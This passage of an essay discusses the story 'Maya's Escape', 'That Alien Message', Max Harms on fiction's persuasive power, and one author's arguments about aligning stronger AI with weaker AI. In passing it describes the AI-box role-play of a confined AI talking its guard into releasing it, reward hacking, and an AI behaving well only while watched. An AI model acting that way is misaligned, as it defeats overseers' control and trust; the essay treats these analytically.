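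The other story, "lw psychosis", is the fifteen-day diary of someone who has started reading LessWrong. On the second day, the diarist writes an essay against assuming that an objective reality exists. The diarist asks a chatbot for counterarguments, but it soon gives in. The next day, a different chatbot replies that the diarist has probably misunderstood Wittgenstein. The diarist becomes frightened of AI, stops sleeping and begins to notice hidden messages, much as Maya does on holiday. Sleep and an apology to the diarist's mother seem to help.

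Its author wrote it to allow several interpretations, as Kay did with her ending. When a reader complained that it was hard to tell what had happened, the author reluctantly offered one interpretation, that every system for understanding the world, even mathematics, rests on assumptions it can't prove. No commenter asked Kay for a similar explanation, perhaps because "Maya's Escape" is easier to follow. We know what Maya does in every scene and what she finds on Jun's table, and are unsure only about why it is there.

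### What a story can do that an essay can't

Yudkowsky's short answer to this, quoted on LessWrong, is "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience." The novelist Max Harms gives a longer answer in an essay published the day his novel about China and artificial general intelligence came out. He starts with Ronald Reagan, who in 1983 watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Reagan then ordered a national security review, and the first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed.

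Harms thinks stories can change minds more than essays do. He argues that they hold people's attention for hundreds of pages, and that readers are less defensive about a character's opinions than about an author's. A novelist can also simplify a situation to bring out the point that matters, and people remember jokes and feelings better than statistics. Finally, we tend to find a detailed account more believable than a vague one, although every added detail is another thing that could be false.

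The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and Harms admits that people who love a certain kind of story may already have been inclined towards its ideas. Still, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) seems to have brought many people to LessWrong. Harms names three AI researchers who have said it helped draw them into work on existential risk. A commenter on his essay remembers a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, where people looked for questions that would divide the group in half. The first one that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" In *When Can Writing Fiction Change the World*, a writer who makes a living from variations on *Pride and Prejudice* suspects that HPMOR drew in a nontrivial share of the essay's readers.

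Harms also warns that nearly everything that makes fiction persuasive works equally well for falsehoods. He once confidently told somebody at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World, because he had read it in a science-fiction novel and half remembered it as a surprising fact. Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake in a 2007 essay listed on LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* page, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". Readers would make the same mistake if "Maya's Escape" left them more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Kay chose what Jun had written on his scrap paper, so it isn't evidence about our world.

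The story conveys what motivated reasoning is like for the person doing it better than an essay that defines the term, because most readers will agree with the definition and assume that it applies to other people. Maya also knows the definition, and it doesn't help her. Readers who agreed with her argument against the simulation hypothesis may feel a little caught out when she picks up the laser pointer. Harms recommends that authors draw attention to their own uncertainty and let readers think before they learn how the story resolves it, and Kay goes further by never resolving it.

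### Is the story about AI?

"Maya's Escape" isn't about AI, at least not openly. It contains no AI system, and no character mentions one, even in a chat channel about simulated worlds. No commenter mentions AI either. Kay replied twice in the comments, once to thank a reader and once about the ambiguity of the ending.

A story can still be about AI without having one in it. In "That Alien Message", every attempt to build a powerful AI melts the hardware, but Yudkowsky says he added this only to keep humans in the story. The humans are in the position of an AI that thinks much faster than its makers, and the aliens are in ours. A commenter on the animated version calls it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" (a thought experiment that makes a conclusion easier to feel) for why vastly superhuman AIs would threaten our existence if they were misaligned and we had no other serious protection. Yudkowsky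 makes this reading easy by discussing superintelligence halfway through and having the humans plan to get "out of the box", while Kay gives her readers no such hints.

In a comment on LessWrong, Kay argues against using a weaker AI to align a more powerful one. She compares the plan to archery, where an arrow aimed slightly off still lands close to the bullseye from a few feet away but lands far from it at a long distance. An error of two degrees, for example, makes the arrow miss by about 10 centimetres at 3 metres and by nearly two and a half metres at 70. Kay thinks that a flaw too small to notice in the weaker AI would likewise grow when that AI aligned the stronger one. She has also made the point as a joke, proposing that since we don't know how to align the paths of asteroids, we should use small asteroids to align the large ones.

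She adds that the humans wouldn't see the flaw until it was too late, because if they could see it, they would have aligned the stronger AI themselves instead of delegating the work. This is less convincing, since people can often check work that they couldn't have done. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a finished grid is correct. Developers might also be able to test and correct an AI at each stage, whereas an archer can't adjust an arrow in flight. Kay's argument therefore depends on whether alignment work is easy enough to check, which the archery comparison doesn't show.

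None of this appears in the story, where nobody is trying to align anything. The story would also be a poor fit for her communication guide, in which she advises people who explain AI risk to stress how much we already depend on technology and not to get stuck in "endless scifi projections" of how a superintelligence might cause destruction. If they must give examples, she wants them to choose familiar dangers, such as pandemics that start in a lab.

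Maya follows some of the guide's other advice well. Kay expects the internet to cut any message into pieces, so she recommends arguments that can stand alone in a few lines, or a large volume of content where that is impossible. Maya's plea, "Let me out", is only three words long, and she sends it in a hundred languages. It becomes a successful meme, but hardly anyone who repeats it means what she meant.

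Kay argues that AI companies should have to prove their products safe, because by the time anyone can prove them dangerous it will be too late to act. Maya's demand for evidence isn't a guide to Kay's views on AI, since it concerns which hypotheses deserve belief. A person could accept it and still take precautions against an unproven danger.

Kay's dream about the swim meet seems more likely than her work on AI to have influenced the story. In *My Weirdest Experience Wasn't*, she says the dream made her ask whether our minds contain other conscious entities, separate from the "I" that speaks to the outside world. Jun, who keeps drifting off and coming back as himself, may have come from the same question.

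### Three possible parallels

If Maya does live in a simulation, she is a mind running on somebody's computer, which makes her an artificial intelligence in a loose sense. Readers may draw comparisons with AI, but these are interpretations that neither Kay nor any commenter proposes.

The story's most obvious parallel is with a confined AI that asks for its freedom. Yudkowsky has acted this out in the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, who plays its guard, to let it out. Maya makes the same request, and she too can't leave unless somebody outside agrees, but she hardly tries to persuade anyone. She offers the overseers nothing and gives them no reason to release her. She doesn't know whether she has a guard, and she publishes every attempt on her blog, while the humans in "That Alien Message" hide even their intelligence. The usual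 fear about a boxed AI is that it would harm the outside world, but Hailey worries about what that world would do to Maya.

Maya is constantly judged, so she can be compared to an AI in training, which developers also score again and again. Kay's guide lists "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted, among the behaviours that current AI systems have shown. Maya has every reason to game her exams and quarterly reviews, but Kay never shows her doing so. Maya wants the scoring to stop. Her grades also don't alter her mind directly, the way training alters an AI's. Developers have to worry that an AI will behave well only while someone is watching, but Maya hopes someone is watching and spends her evenings trying to get their attention.

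Her suggestion that the overseers might have made an awful universe by accident could also apply to us. If we could create minds that suffer, we might do it during an experiment, without cruelty and without noticing. Yudkowsky touches on this in "That Alien Message" when he discusses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to the simpler ones. He writes that, taken literally, it would create infinitely many sentient beings "trapped inside the computations", which "scarcely seems ethical", and he is glad that it is only a formalism.

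This comparison holds even if the overseers mean well, but it rests on a single remark Maya makes over pizza. Most of the suffering in the story has causes inside Maya's world, such as red ink, quarterly reviews and lectures after midnight, and the people responsible could have stopped without help from the overseers. We would first have to find out whether an AI could suffer at all, whereas readers never doubt that Maya can, because the story shows her thoughts from the first line.

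Fiction may have an advantage in getting people to see a machine as a person. A commenter on Harms's essay cites the philosopher Richard Rorty, who argued that the basic moral question is whom we recognize as a person, and that stories about women and slaves helped privileged people see them as people. The commenter thinks films like *Wall-E* may prepare us to do the same for robots, but also that there are very good reasons not to build conscious machines now. "Maya's Escape" could have a similar effect on readers who take the simulation literally, since they will have spent the whole story sympathizing with a computer program.
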